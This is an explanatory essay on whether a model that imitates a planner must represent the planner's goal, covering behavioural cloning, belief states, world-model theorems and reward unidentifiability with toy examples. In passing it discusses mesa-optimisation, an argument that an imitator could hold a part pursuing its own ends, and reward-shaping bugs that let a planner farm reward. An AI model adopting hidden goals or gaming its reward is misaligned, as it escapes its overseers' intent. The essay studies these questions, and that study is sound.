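# Does imitating a goal-directed planner well require representing its objective?

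## Two accounts of what a planner's student learns

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a skill from records of how a person or another system behaves. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, define it as an attempt to approximate an expert's policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The expert may be a human driver or a scheduling algorithm. Often it is a planner, a person or system that picks actions by comparing their expected consequences against an objective. The objective may be a goal, such as an object to reach, or a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. A student, or imitator, is a model that learns from the records to predict or reproduce the planner's actions. The student doesn't have to be given the objective, and under the definition in *Underactuated Robotics*,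 an MIT course text, it needs no explicit cost or reward function.

It is disputed whether a student that imitates a planner well ends up representing the planner's objective anyway, or learns only something like the planner's habits. The difference matters most in situations that the records do not cover.

The simplest way to train a student is behavioural cloning, in which engineers collect pairs of situation and action and fit a model to them by supervised learning. ALVINN, a 1988 self-driving project at Carnegie Mellon University, used this method. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes its network. It had 30 by 32 input units for the image, one hidden layer of five units, and 30 output units for the action, and none was designed to represent a destination.

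Distillation, a close relative of behavioural cloning, trains one model on the outputs of another, here a planner or a larger model. Those outputs often include more than the chosen action. In Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis's example of a car at a crossroads, a behavioural clone gets only the label "right", while a distilled student gets something like "right 80 per cent, left 20 per cent" and has to match the whole distribution. The extra numbers can matter because they carry some information about what the planner was comparing.

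### One room, two students

Suppose a room contains two objects, A and B. A planner's goal is to reach A, and it always walks there. In all fifty recordings of the planner, A happens to be on the left and B on the right. Two students train on these recordings. One learns "go to A" and the other learns "go left".

Behavioural cloning cannot separate the two students. Training reduces a standard score called the log loss, which is the average of −log p over the recordings, where p is the probability the student gave to the planner's actual move. Both students give "left" a probability of 1 every time, so both have a loss of 0, and another fifty thousand recordings of the same sort would not change that. Distillation, which trains a student to match the planner's probabilities, would help only if those probabilities varied with something that "go left" ignores. For example, if the planner gave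 "left" a lower probability when A was further away, a student that always gave "left" the same probability could not match it, though "look at whatever is on the left" would still work as well as "look at A".

If the objects are swapped, the planner walks right to reach A, and so does the student that learned "go to A". The student that learned "go left" walks left and reaches B. The swapped room is a diagnostic situation, meaning one in which a student that has the goal acts differently from a student that has only the mapping. Researchers have tested both infants and neural networks in versions of it.

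Several fields have their own words for this contrast. *Disentangled Representations for Causal Cognition* (2024) recounts that research on animal cognition uses "imitation" in a narrow sense, for copying the demonstrator's actions, and "emulation" for attending to the outcome of those actions. Engineers have a different method for each. Osa and colleagues write behavioural cloning as u = π(x, s), which maps the state x and context s directly to the action u. Inverse reinforcement learning instead assumes that the demonstrator's policy maximises some expected total reward, recovers the reward function from the demonstrations, and then looks for a policy that does well by it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis describe this as a shift from asking how an expert acts to asking why.

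In inverse reinforcement learning, the student represents an objective because an engineer designed it to. The same is true in *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (2019), where a system extracts a goal from a video of a person performing a task. The goal is a list of conditions, such as the cracker box being in storage, and a robot plans its own way to meet them in a different environment. The dispute concerns behavioural cloning and distillation, where the engineer trains the student only to map situations to actions, and any objective it learned would have to arise without being built in.

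### The goal account and the mapping account

On the goal account, good prediction pushes a student towards inferring the planner's goal and computing what would serve it. Krueger (2019) gives a strong version of this account in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*. If a flexible model with a reasonable preference for simple explanations is trained to imitate decisions that come out of a planning process, it should end up with a good approximation of that process. In a reply under the post, he traces the argument to an intuition that a preference for simplicity will tend to favour something like a planning process over something like a lookup table.

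The room example helps explain why someone would believe this. If all fifty recordings are identical, "go left" is as short a rule as "go to A". If the recordings vary, so that A is sometimes in the corner, behind a chair, or next to a door that may be shut, the list of rules for handling each layout grows with each variation, while "go to A by whatever route is open" stays the same length. Training a student to predict all of these recordings therefore creates pressure to replace the list with the goal. Krueger does not expect the student to learn exactly the right goal. In his example, a human plans only a limited time ahead, and the imitator infers the planning but misses the limit.

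The mapping account starts from how a trained network solves problems. Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* distinguishes two kinds of optimiser. A direct optimiser looks for an answer when it is given a problem, as a chess program does when it searches the tree of possible moves. An amortised optimiser has already fitted a function from many problems to their solutions, and it answers a new problem with a single pass through that function. Planners are direct optimisers, while supervised learning, including behavioural cloning, produces amortised ones. In an unfamiliar situation, a student trained this way generalises from the solutions in its data and does no fresh optimisation. Millidge adds that the two would still differ with unlimited computing power, because the direct optimiser would find the best solution, while the amortised one would find the best estimate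 of the solution given its data.

A state-action mapping is a learned association from situations to actions that makes no use of what the actions are for. It can still be extremely rich. If the recordings show A in twenty places, a good mapping will take the student to A in a twenty-first place that lies between them. But it cannot work out an action from the purpose when the recorded cases give no guidance. In an example from Osa and colleagues, a human demonstrates a movement that goes round an obstacle to a robot that cannot perceive the obstacle. The robot learns the detour and will keep making it even when there is no obstacle.

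If the goal account is right, a student from the room, given enough variety in its recordings, should follow A when the objects trade places, find its way around unfamiliar furniture, and get better at both as its prediction improves. Its errors should look like those of a planner competently pursuing a slightly mistaken objective. If the mapping account is right, the student should do well in situations like those in its recordings and worse as situations differ more from them. When it errs, it should take the action that suited the most similar recorded case. More data would widen the range of situations it handles well, but its performance would still decline outside that range.

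The two accounts are closer than this makes them sound, because a proponent of each concedes something. Millidge allows that for some problems the best way to fit the solutions may be to solve the problem, so a direct optimiser could form inside the mapping. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this mesa-optimisation, meaning that a learned model is itself an optimiser. Millidge thinks this is difficult for networks that compute in a fixed number of steps, since search needs iteration and branching, but he says he is uncertain. Krueger notes that a human's decisions may depend on information the imitator never gets, and that without it the student's solution may look very different. He also thinks engineers could restrict the model to prevent planning-like solutions. The remaining disagreement is about which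 students, on which data, stop generalising from recorded actions and start computing new ones, which is an empirical question.

### Three meanings of "representing the objective"

People who agree on every fact about a student may still disagree on whether it "represents the planner's objective", because they mean different things by the phrase. We can distinguish these meanings by changing the room so that the planner's goal is sometimes A and sometimes B, and the planner wears a badge that shows which.

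In the weakest sense, a student represents the planner's goal if somebody can decode the goal from the student's activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Researchers usually do this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a quantity out of those numbers. Suppose that the object the planner wants happens to be on the left in every recording, whichever object it is. The badge is in the student's camera image, so it may well leave a trace in the activations, and a probe could then name the planner's goal every time. Yet "left" is always the correct prediction, so the student can ignore the badge when it chooses where to walk. If a researcher intervened on the activations of a student that ignores the badge, flipping the trace from A to B, the student would still walk left, because the decodable goal doesn't affect its choice.

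A stronger meaning requires that the student use the goal to choose its actions. If the recordings always put A on the left and B on the right, while the planner's goal still varies, a student must use the badge to predict well. Its internal trace of the badge is then a goal variable, meaning an internal quantity that varies with the planner's goal and affects the student's predictions. Flipping that variable reverses the student's direction. But this student may have learned only to go where A used to stand. If so, when the objects are swapped and it sees a badge with an A on it, it walks left to B. It uses the goal, but its behaviour in the new room does not serve that goal. Some would object that such a student represents only the badge, and would say a student represents the goal only if it compares possible actions by whether they lead to A. That requirement is reasonable, but it is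 much harder to check than whether an intervention changes the student's direction, and the two should not be confused.

The remaining meaning requires only that the student do what the goal would recommend in new situations. A student can meet this requirement without comparing consequences internally. Suppose A is red and the planner again wants only A. A student that turns until red fills the middle of its camera image and then walks forward will reach A in the swapped room and in most others. It has no goal variable, and with a single goal such a variable would never change. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) makes the same point with the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play at a high level by reacting to the position, without any tree search. A mechanical description of the network would be a long list of apparently arbitrary weights, but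 describing it as wanting to win takes very few words.

Behaviour alone is unreliable evidence of a goal, though. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that one can interpret any system with outputs as pursuing a goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be said to have the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees. On this reading, the student that learned "go left" also has a goal, which is to be at the left-hand wall, and it always pursues that goal. The behavioural meaning therefore has content only if one names the goal beforehand and asks whether the student acts as an agent that wants A should, because some goal will always fit the behaviour.

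Orseau and colleagues offer a way to compare the readings. They describe a system either as a device, by its input-output mapping, or as an agent, by the function it optimises. In their toy grid world, a device is a table with 24 entries, one for each combination of the cell in front and the last move. Each entry names one of four moves, so there are on the order of 10^14 possible tables. An agent there has one of four goals, each a balloon of a different colour. Let G be the probability of the observed moves under a weighted mixture of all the agents, and D their probability under a mixture of all the devices. If the prior odds are even, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the system is an agent as G / (G + D).

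The simplest case is the room with one agent ("wants A") and one device ("always left"), neither of which ever makes an error. Every recording with A on the left has probability 1 under both descriptions, so the result stays at one half however many recordings there are. A single swapped trial, with A on the right, separates the two. If the walker turns right, D becomes zero and the result becomes 1. If the walker turns left, G becomes zero and the result becomes 0.

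### Two meanings of "imitating well"

"Imitating well" is also ambiguous. It may mean that the student makes few errors in situations like those in the recordings. Both the training score and a test on held-back recordings measure this. Or it may mean that the student matches the planner everywhere, including in the swapped room and in rooms nobody has thought of yet.

In the original room, with one goal and A always on the left, a student can achieve low error on situations like the recorded ones without representing the objective in any of the three meanings, since "go left" scores perfectly. A student that matches the planner everywhere goes to A whenever the planner does, so as long as the planner acts sensibly on its goal, the student represents the objective in the behavioural meaning by definition. Whether the goal must also be decodable or in use is a substantive question that remains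 open. Anyone who answers the title question with a plain yes or no has probably assumed one meaning of imitating well and one meaning of representing the objective.

Real cases fall in between. As Osa and colleagues point out, demonstrating every situation is usually impractical, so the student often meets states that the demonstrator never visited, sometimes because of its own mistakes. The more varied the recordings, the less the two meanings differ, because some situations that would have been diagnostic are now among those recorded.

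Matching the planner also differs from serving its goal. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that some tasks require the expert's exact path, while others allow a different path to a similar result. If the planner always walks round the edge of the room out of habit, and a student cuts straight across to A, the student serves the goal better but imitates the planner less closely.

### Predicting a goal and having one

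A student may represent the planner's goal, in every sense above, as a fact about the planner, but this does not imply that the student wants anything. Someone who has watched a colleague for years may know which job she wants, and use that to predict what she will do, without wanting the job or wanting her to get it.

Cohen and Hutter use this distinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* to answer an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky argues that an imitator able to simulate people reasoning from ends to means must contain a part that can reason that way, and that this part will pursue its own ends. Cohen and Hutter reply that such a part would take in a goal, a set of available actions, and a model of how the actions affect the world, and would return a plan. If the goal is to manufacture computers and the actions are keystrokes, the plan will consist of emails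 to send and payments to make, and no computers will be made until somebody sends the emails. Inside an imitator, the plan serves as a prediction of what a person would do, and Yudkowsky's argument does not show that any part of the imitator would carry it out.

Engineers often do carry out a student's predictions. If they connect its output to a robot's legs, a prediction that the planner will go to A takes the robot to A. Whether the student is predicting the planner or has adopted A as its own goal may not matter to somebody in the robot's way, but it affects what the robot does next. Suppose the planner gives up at noon and leaves. The predicting student then heads for the door, while a student that had adopted A as its goal would keep going for A. If A is instead behind a screen where the planner never thinks to look, the predictor sends the robot on the planner's fruitless search, and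 the adopter goes behind the screen if it can work out where A is.

In both of these cases, a student that adopts the goal imitates the planner less well than one that only predicts it, so training would penalize adopting the goal if the recordings contained such cases. But when the planner always reaches A and never stops pursuing it, both students act the same way, and the recordings can't distinguish them, just as they couldn't distinguish "go to A" from "go left".

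## When accurate prediction requires a goal variable

A model trained to imitate a planner that always pursues the same goal can predict it optimally without representing that goal. If the goal varies between recordings and the model can't observe it directly, an optimal predictor must retain whatever information the planner's past actions give about the goal. This follows from Bayes' rule, but only under conditions that many datasets don't meet.

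### Two goals in a corridor

Suppose a planner walks along a corridor with A at the left end and B at the right. It keeps one goal throughout each recording, A in half the recordings and B in the other half. Each step goes toward the goal with probability 0.9 and, by mistake, away from it with probability 0.1. The student's camera shows only the floor around the planner's feet, which looks the same everywhere, so the student can't infer past moves from the planner's position. It has only the list of steps so far.

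Before the first step, the best it can do is to give "left" a probability of 0.5. Then the planner steps left. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal after some evidence is proportional to its probability beforehand times the probability of that evidence under that goal:

P(A | left) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The next step can go left because the goal is A and the planner walks toward it, or because the goal is B and the planner slips. The probability that it goes left is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two steps to the left, the probability that the goal is A is 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988, and the probability that the third step goes left is about 0.890. A student that ignores the history predicts left with probability 0.5 at every step.

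A student that ignores the history and predicts 0.5 has a log loss of ln 2, about 0.69 nats, at every step (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). For the student that uses Bayes' rule, the expected loss after one step is −0.82 ln 0.82 − 0.18 ln 0.18, about 0.47. After two steps, it is about 0.35 if the steps agree, which happens 82 per cent of the time, and 0.69 if they cancel out, for an average of about 0.41. Because the slips are random, no student can get its expected loss below about 0.33, even with the goal as an input.

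### Belief states and sufficient statistics

The calculation generalises to any number of goals and situations, provided that the planner's choice depends only on its goal and its present situation:

P(next action | history, situation) = Σ P(next action | situation, goal) × P(goal | history), summed over the goals

P(goal | history) ∝ P(goal) × the product, over past steps, of P(action | situation, goal)

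The probabilities of how the world responded to each action drop out of the second line because they are the same whatever the planner wanted. The second line is also a formula for inverse planning, which means inferring an agent's goal by asking which goal would make its actions sensible. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) has a fuller version, in which the planner's beliefs about the world are also unknown. There, the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−β × cost), where cost is the cost of the best plan for reaching the goal after the action, and β measures how reliably the agent picks low-cost plans. In the corridor, the remaining walk is two steps longer after a step the wrong way than after a step the right way. If each step has a cost of 1, odds of 0.9 to 0.1 correspond to a β of about 1.1.

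The history affects the prediction only through P(goal | history). This distribution is the belief state, the probabilities that the observations so far justify for hidden facts, here the planner's goal. It is a sufficient statistic, meaning it supports predictions as good as those from the full history. The corridor allows an even shorter summary, the number of left steps minus the number of right steps, d. The odds on A are 9 to the power d, so a student needs to store only d. If the planner could change its goal partway through a recording, d would no longer be enough, because a recent step would be better evidence of its current goal than an old one.

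So far this shows only that a student can predict optimally by tracking the goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, observes that the classical results on belief states in control theory have the same limit, since they show that an optimal controller can work from a belief state but leave open whether it has to. The stronger claim follows for a student that minimises log loss, because expected log loss has a single minimum, at the true probabilities. A student that reaches this minimum must give "left" a probability of 0.1 + 0.8 × P(A | history). An observer can therefore recover the belief from the student's output, whatever kind of network produced it. If the output is 0.82, for example, the probability that the goal is A is (0.82 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.9. Two histories with different beliefs must also lead to different internal states at the moment of prediction, since they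 lead to different outputs.

Real students don't reach the minimum loss, but the result still holds approximately for those that come close. Suppose a corridor student's expected loss is within 0.01 nats of the best possible. Pinsker's inequality then limits the root-mean-square error in its predictions to about 0.07, and in its implied goal probability to about 0.09. The constraint is weaker when the planner's behaviour differs less between goals. If the planner stepped toward its goal with probability 0.55 instead of 0.9, a student that ignored the history would be within 0.01 nats of the best possible loss.

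### What a student must remember for later

The corridor student uses its belief at every step. In a different building, the planner again wears its goal badge, but the badge is visible only in the first frame, and the planner walks ten steps straight ahead before the passage forks toward A and B. For those ten steps the next action is "ahead" whichever goal the planner has, so a student that hasn't retained the goal predicts them as well as one that has, but at the fork it has to guess which way the planner will turn.

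Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) use this reasoning in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* to explain why a model trained only to predict the next item in a sequence should hold information about the whole future. Two pasts may differ in a way that doesn't matter for the next item but does for a later one, and a model that has dropped the difference will have a higher loss on that later item. They expect the same of a language model trained on text from different users. The user is a hidden component that stays the same within a sequence, and the model has to infer it from the context.

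The strength of this conclusion depends on the type of network. A recurrent network passes a single internal state forward and cannot look back, so whatever it will need at the fork has to be in that state at every step on the way. Shai and colleagues base this on a corollary that Shalizi and Crutchfield proved in 2001. A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, can access every earlier item each time it makes a prediction. It could make no use of the badge for ten steps and then retrieve it at the fork. Shai and colleagues therefore call the implication for transformers "much less obvious" and treat it as a hypothesis, which they supported by finding belief states in the activations of small trained transformers. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) overstates their claim when it credits them with having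 shown that transformers which minimise the loss must represent the distribution over the entire future.

The argument also leaves open what form the information takes. For one of the tasks Shai and colleagues used, someone hand-built a transformer that predicts perfectly without representing its belief states linearly, the form that the simplest probes detect.

### Variety of goals and variety of layouts

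If every planner in the recordings wants A, P(A | history) is 1 from the start. The sum over goals has one term, and the prediction reduces to P(next action | situation, A), which is a function of the situation alone. In the corridor, the student gives "left" a probability of 0.9 at every step and reaches the lowest possible loss of 0.33 without memory. The mapping from situations to actions already reflects the goal, so the Bayesian argument gives no reason to expect the student to represent the goal separately, however well it predicts.

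Varying the goals creates pressure to learn a goal variable, but doesn't by itself create pressure to work out what would serve the goal. The corridor student needs only d and a rule that turns d into a probability. This amounts to learning that some walkers tend to go left and others right, because nothing in the recordings connects that tendency with the objects at the ends. If somebody swaps A and B halfway through a walk, in view of the planner, the planner turns round, but the student, having seen six steps to the left, confidently predicts a seventh. The student's internal count is a goal variable, but it doesn't represent wanting A in a way that would help it predict steps in a changed corridor.

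Varying the layout instead pushes a student toward computing how to reach a fixed goal. Suppose the only goal is A, and the planner, A and five chairs occupy seven different tiles on a floor of five tiles by five. There are about 20 million such arrangements, so 50,000 recorded moves, each from a different one, would cover about a quarter of one per cent of them. Interpolation will take a student some of the way, but moving one chair can reverse the best first step, so similar arrangements don't always share an answer. A short procedure can handle them all by searching outwards from A over the free tiles until it reaches the planner, then stepping back along the path. The goal can stay a constant in this procedure, like the size of the floor.

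When goals vary, the proof shows that any student at the minimum loss has the belief. Varied layouts allow no similar proof that the student has the search procedure, because a table with 20 million correct entries reaches the same minimum. Practical limits still favour the procedure, since no one has enough recordings to fill in the table or a network of practical size that could store it. Whether training finds the procedure or a patchwork of rules that covers most arrangements depends on which functions networks learn easily, and that can't be derived from Bayes' rule.

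The case for a goal variable is stronger when goals and layouts vary together, because inferring the goal then requires knowing how the planner would act under each goal in each layout. Suppose chairs block the way on the left, so that the shortest route to A, like the route to B, begins with a step to the right. The planner takes that step with probability 0.9 under either goal, so seeing it should leave the probability of B at 0.5. A student that only counts steps puts the probability of B at 0.9. If the routes diverge at the next tile, it gives the step toward B a probability of 0.82 where the correct figure is 0.5. To avoid such mistakes across millions of arrangements, the student needs P(action | situation, goal), which is the planner's own policy, for every goal it considers. So the student must contain something that reproduces this policy for each candidate goal, at least on the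 arrangements in its training data, though in principle that could be a very large table.

Exact inference over a planner's possible goals takes a lot of computation. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) lists the need to enumerate every possible goal as a drawback of Bayesian inverse planning. A planner with ten thousand possible goals requires ten thousand policies, evaluated at each step, and a network of ordinary size would have to approximate this calculation.

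### Distinctions a good predictor can drop

Even where goals vary, the student needs only the part of the goal that affects its predictions. If some planners want to eat A and others want to sell it, but both kinds walk to it in the same way, the student's belief about which kind it is watching never changes and doesn't help it predict. Nayebi concludes more generally that no theorem of this sort can show that an agent must distinguish internal states that its tasks never test. Many details of an objective go untested in this way, and several different rewards can fit the same behaviour.

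Sometimes the current state shows everything the student needs to know about the planner's past. The corridor example requires that the planner's position show nothing of its past. If the camera took in the whole corridor and every recording started in the middle, a planner two tiles to the left of the middle would have d = 2. An optimal rule would then be to predict left whenever the planner is left of the middle, with a probability that rises with the distance. This rule is a state-action mapping, and it reaches the minimum. The belief about the goal must still be recoverable from the student's output, but the student gets it from the planner's position without inferring anything from past actions. Many practical recordings are like this. For example, a driver in the right-hand lane with the indicator on has already made her next turn visible.

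Tracking the goal reduces loss only slightly when one of the goals is rare. Suppose that only one recording in a hundred has B as the goal. A student that ignores the history and always gives "left" a probability of 0.892 has an expected loss of about 0.342 nats per step, compared with 0.325 for one that always knows the goal. Tracking the goal could therefore reduce the loss by at most 0.017 nats per step, about a twentieth of the possible reduction when the goals are equally likely. A student trained on finite data, with other things to learn, may never start tracking the goal. It would then predict badly on the recordings where the goal is B, with little effect on its average loss.

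The size of the hidden process matters in a similar way. Shai and colleagues tested processes with three to five states. They note that for natural language or a board game, a full belief state would have more dimensions than the network has room for, so a network could represent it only in compressed form. What the network would keep is an open question. My guess is that it would keep whatever lowers the loss most. If so, it should keep a frequent goal that changes many actions and discard a rare one that changes few.

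### Capable agents and models of the world

Theorems from a group at Google DeepMind can look like a stronger version of the same argument. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) considered an agent that makes a decision to maximise a known utility function and has to keep doing well when its environment changes. The agent is told what has changed but cannot retrain. They measured performance by regret, the gap in expected utility between the agent's policy and the best one. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had some treatment with uncertain effects. To keep making good decisions, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms. Richens and Everitt proved that, in almost all environments of the type they consider, anyone who knows the low-regret decisions under a large enough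 set of such changes can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the environment. The proof mixes the changes in different proportions, finds the mixtures at which the best decision flips, and solves for the unknown probabilities. The reconstruction is exact for an optimal agent, and for small regret its error grows in proportion to the regret.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the goal instead of the environment. Its agent takes as input a goal, which is a sequence of up to n outcomes to bring about in order. For any goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Its choices between goals reveal what it has learned. Suppose a step onto a slippery tile succeeds with probability 0.7. The agent must try the step ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals, either that at most r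 tries succeed or that more than r do. An optimal agent chooses "more than r" up to r = 6, because seven or more successes have a probability of 0.65. At r = 7 it switches, because seven or fewer have a probability of 0.62. An observer who sees the switch at 7 can infer that the tile's probability is near 0.7.

For a transition of probability P, Richens and colleagues' theorem bounds the error of such an estimate by √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). With P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, that is about 0.075. The method requires an agent that is competent at long sequences. For agents that pursue only what their next step can achieve, they proved that no procedure can extract any information about the probabilities from the policy, because such an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to work, not how likely. They also tried the method on agents trained in a random environment with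 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank as the agents mastered longer sequences.

Later work has relaxed the conditions. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random, if δ is below one half, and to agents that don't see the full state. Nayebi replaces competence at every goal with low average regret over a family of tests, and derives that agents with partial views need memory that resembles a belief state. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) instead narrows the claim. It argues that no agent can be competent at everything in a big enough world, so an agent needs to model only the transitions that matter for the goals it can achieve.

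A world model need not represent anyone's objective. An agent could know how slippery every tile is to three decimal places and have no information about which object a planner in the same room is after. Richens and colleagues explain that planning derives a policy from a world model and a goal, inverse planning recovers the goal from a policy and a world model, and their theorem recovers the world model from a policy and a goal. In their theorem, the experimenter gives the agent the goal and so already knows it. The 2024 theorem likewise takes the utility function as given and doesn't allow it to change.

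An ordinary imitator doesn't meet the theorem's hypotheses either, because a student trained on the planner's steps has no input for a goal and hasn't been shown to be competent at a wide range of goals. Where the theorem does apply, it shows that the agent's policy encodes the transition probabilities, but Richens and colleagues say explicitly that this doesn't mean the agent uses them to plan. For example, an enormous table listing what to do for each goal would satisfy the theorem.

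One can apply the 2024 theorem to imitation by treating the planner as part of the environment, because Richens and Everitt count prediction tasks such as classification among the decisions they cover. The variables would include the layout, the planner's goal and the planner's next action. The student's decision would be its guess at that action, with a utility of 1 if it is correct. If the student kept guessing nearly as well as possible after any change to the goal or the layout, once told of the change, then under the theorem's other conditions its guesses would encode an approximate causal model in which the goal influences the action. That is close to what the goal account claims. But this result assumes a student that matches the planner almost everywhere, which low error on recorded situations doesn't guarantee. A proponent of the mapping account can accept the theorem and say that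 cloned students don't meet its condition.

A student that has the planner's objective might still mispredict the planner in a new environment, because the planner acts on its own beliefs about the world. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. Observers see its choices, the patients' blood pressure and the patients' outcomes, which are the utility it maximises. The AI then has to treat new patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models for the AI that both fit everything the observers have seen but favour different treatments for the new patients. Past behaviour can sometimes rule out a choice, depending on how common that blood pressure level was in the old data, but in this example it rules out neither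 treatment, even though the observers know the objective.

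## Why a planner's behaviour does not fix its objective

An observer can know exactly what a planner does in every situation and still be unable to tell what its objective is. Researchers ran into this problem as soon as they tried inverse reinforcement learning, which recovers a reward function from behaviour. The same problem limits a student that learns from recordings of the planner, because those recordings contain only behaviour.

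### Many rewards for one policy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, asked which rewards would make an observed policy optimal, supposing the observer also knows how the environment responds to each action. A reward passes their test if the planner could never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to its policy. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the test for rewards that attach to states. The policy π is optimal for the reward R exactly when, for every action a,

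(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state, P_π and P_a hold the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The planner multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, once for each step of delay.

Each line of this condition is a linear inequality, so the rewards that satisfy it usually fill a region. If R satisfies it, so do 2R and R plus a constant. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies it, because no action would have earned more. In the room with two objects, a planner that always walks to A might value only A, value B half as much as A, or value neither. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy. They proposed picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This selects a single reward but gives no evidence that the planner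 acted on it.

### A reward that pays for something else

Some rewards in the region are the same reward in other units, like prices in dollars and cents. Others pay for different things. Suppose a planner stands in a doorway, with object B one step to its left. To its right is a mat, and one step beyond the mat is object A. Reaching either object ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. Here are two rewards it might have:

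| Move | Reward for objects | Reward for the mat |
|---|---|---|
| Doorway to mat | 0 | 9 |
| Mat to A | 10 | 0 |
| Doorway to B | 6 | 6 |
| Mat back to doorway | 0 | −10 |

With the reward for objects, going right is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going left is worth 6, so the planner goes right. With the reward for the mat, going right is worth 9 straight away and nothing after that, and going left is still worth 6, so it still goes right. Once on the mat, the planner can choose A or step back and try again. With the reward for objects, A is worth 10 and stepping back is worth 8.1. With the reward for the mat, they are worth 0 and −1.9. The planner prefers A by 1.9 in both cases, so it behaves the same under both rewards, although the reward for the mat gives it nothing for reaching A.

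The two rewards differ by potential-based shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, with zero for states that end the episode, and replace the reward R(s, a, s′) for moving from s to s′ by

R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 10 on the mat and 0 elsewhere. Along any route the added terms cancel, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, which the planner cannot influence. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that additions of this form leave the optimal policy unchanged, and that no other kind is guaranteed to do so without further assumptions about the environment. They also traced several well-known bugs in reward design to bonuses that lack this form. Without the −10 for stepping back, the bonus in the example would lack it too, and the planner would shuttle between doorway and mat, collecting 9 on every other step,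 for a total of about 47.

### Which ambiguities matter for which use

Not knowing which of these rewards is the true one is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result for the intended use. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) compares the rewards that a kind of data cannot distinguish with the rewards that are interchangeable for a given use. It shows that the ambiguity in most kinds of data is harmless when the aim is to find an optimal policy for the same environment.

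The ambiguity in a planner's objective starts to matter when the environment changes. Suppose a step across a wet floor succeeds with probability 0.7, and a planner chooses it over a sure reward of 0.5. The planner may value a success at 1 and a slip at 0, or a success at 0 and a slip at about 2.33, since 0.3 × 2.33 is also about 0.7. Either way, it acts the same on the wet floor. On a dry floor, where steps succeed with probability 0.95, the step is worth 0.95 to a planner that values success but only about 0.12 to one that values slipping, so the first still takes the step and the second takes the sure reward. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an action's outcome probabilities differ in the new environment, then for any expected payoff, some reward function fits all the old behaviour and gives the action that payoff in the new environment. The proof relies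 on rewards that can depend on an action's outcome, as the reward for slipping does.

States that the planner never visits cause a similar problem. If it never goes into the cellar, almost any reward inside the cellar fits its behaviour, provided the penalty for going in is large enough to keep it out.

A planner that makes mistakes can reveal more about its objective. One that always takes its best option in the doorway shows only that going right, worth 9, is better than the alternative, worth 6. If the planner instead chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × value), as in the formula for inverse planning, and the observer knows β is 1, it goes right about 95 per cent of the time. If A were worth 7 instead of 10, it would go right only 57 per cent of the time. Skalse and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, such behaviour determines the reward up to potential-based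 shaping and the kind of trade between outcomes that the wet floor allows. Distillation can pass this extra information to a student if the planner's probabilities reflect its values in this way.

### A planner that wants the opposite, or nothing

In all of these examples, the planner is competent or makes errors of a known kind, and only its reward is unknown. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats the planner's competence as unknown too. It splits an agent into a reward R and a planning function p, which turns any reward into a policy and includes all the agent's biases. A pair (p, R) fits the behaviour if p(R) equals the observed policy.

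In the doorway example, one pair that fits combines a function that maximises total reward with rewards of 10 for A and 6 for B. Another combines a function that minimises total reward with rewards of −10 for A and −6 for B. This function goes right because −9 is lower than −6. A third combines a reward of zero with a function that returns "right from the doorway, onward from the mat" whatever reward it receives. Any reward fits any behaviour when paired with a function that ignores its input and returns that behaviour.

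Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker hand to show that the same action can fit two exactly opposite rewards. Alice has a full house that only four tens can beat, Bob is betting with great confidence, and she calls. She may want his money and judge from the odds that he is unlikely to hold the tens. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and take his confidence as a sign that he does hold them. They add that her algorithm could show which reward she has, if one version estimated Bob's hand from the cards and the other from his manner, but only to someone who already knew what the algorithm's variables stood for.

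The function that ignores its reward formalises the mapping account. It maps states to actions, and the zero reward paired with it means that those actions serve no goal. Giving it a new reward does not change its output, just as the student that ignores the badge walks left whichever goal a researcher writes into its activations.

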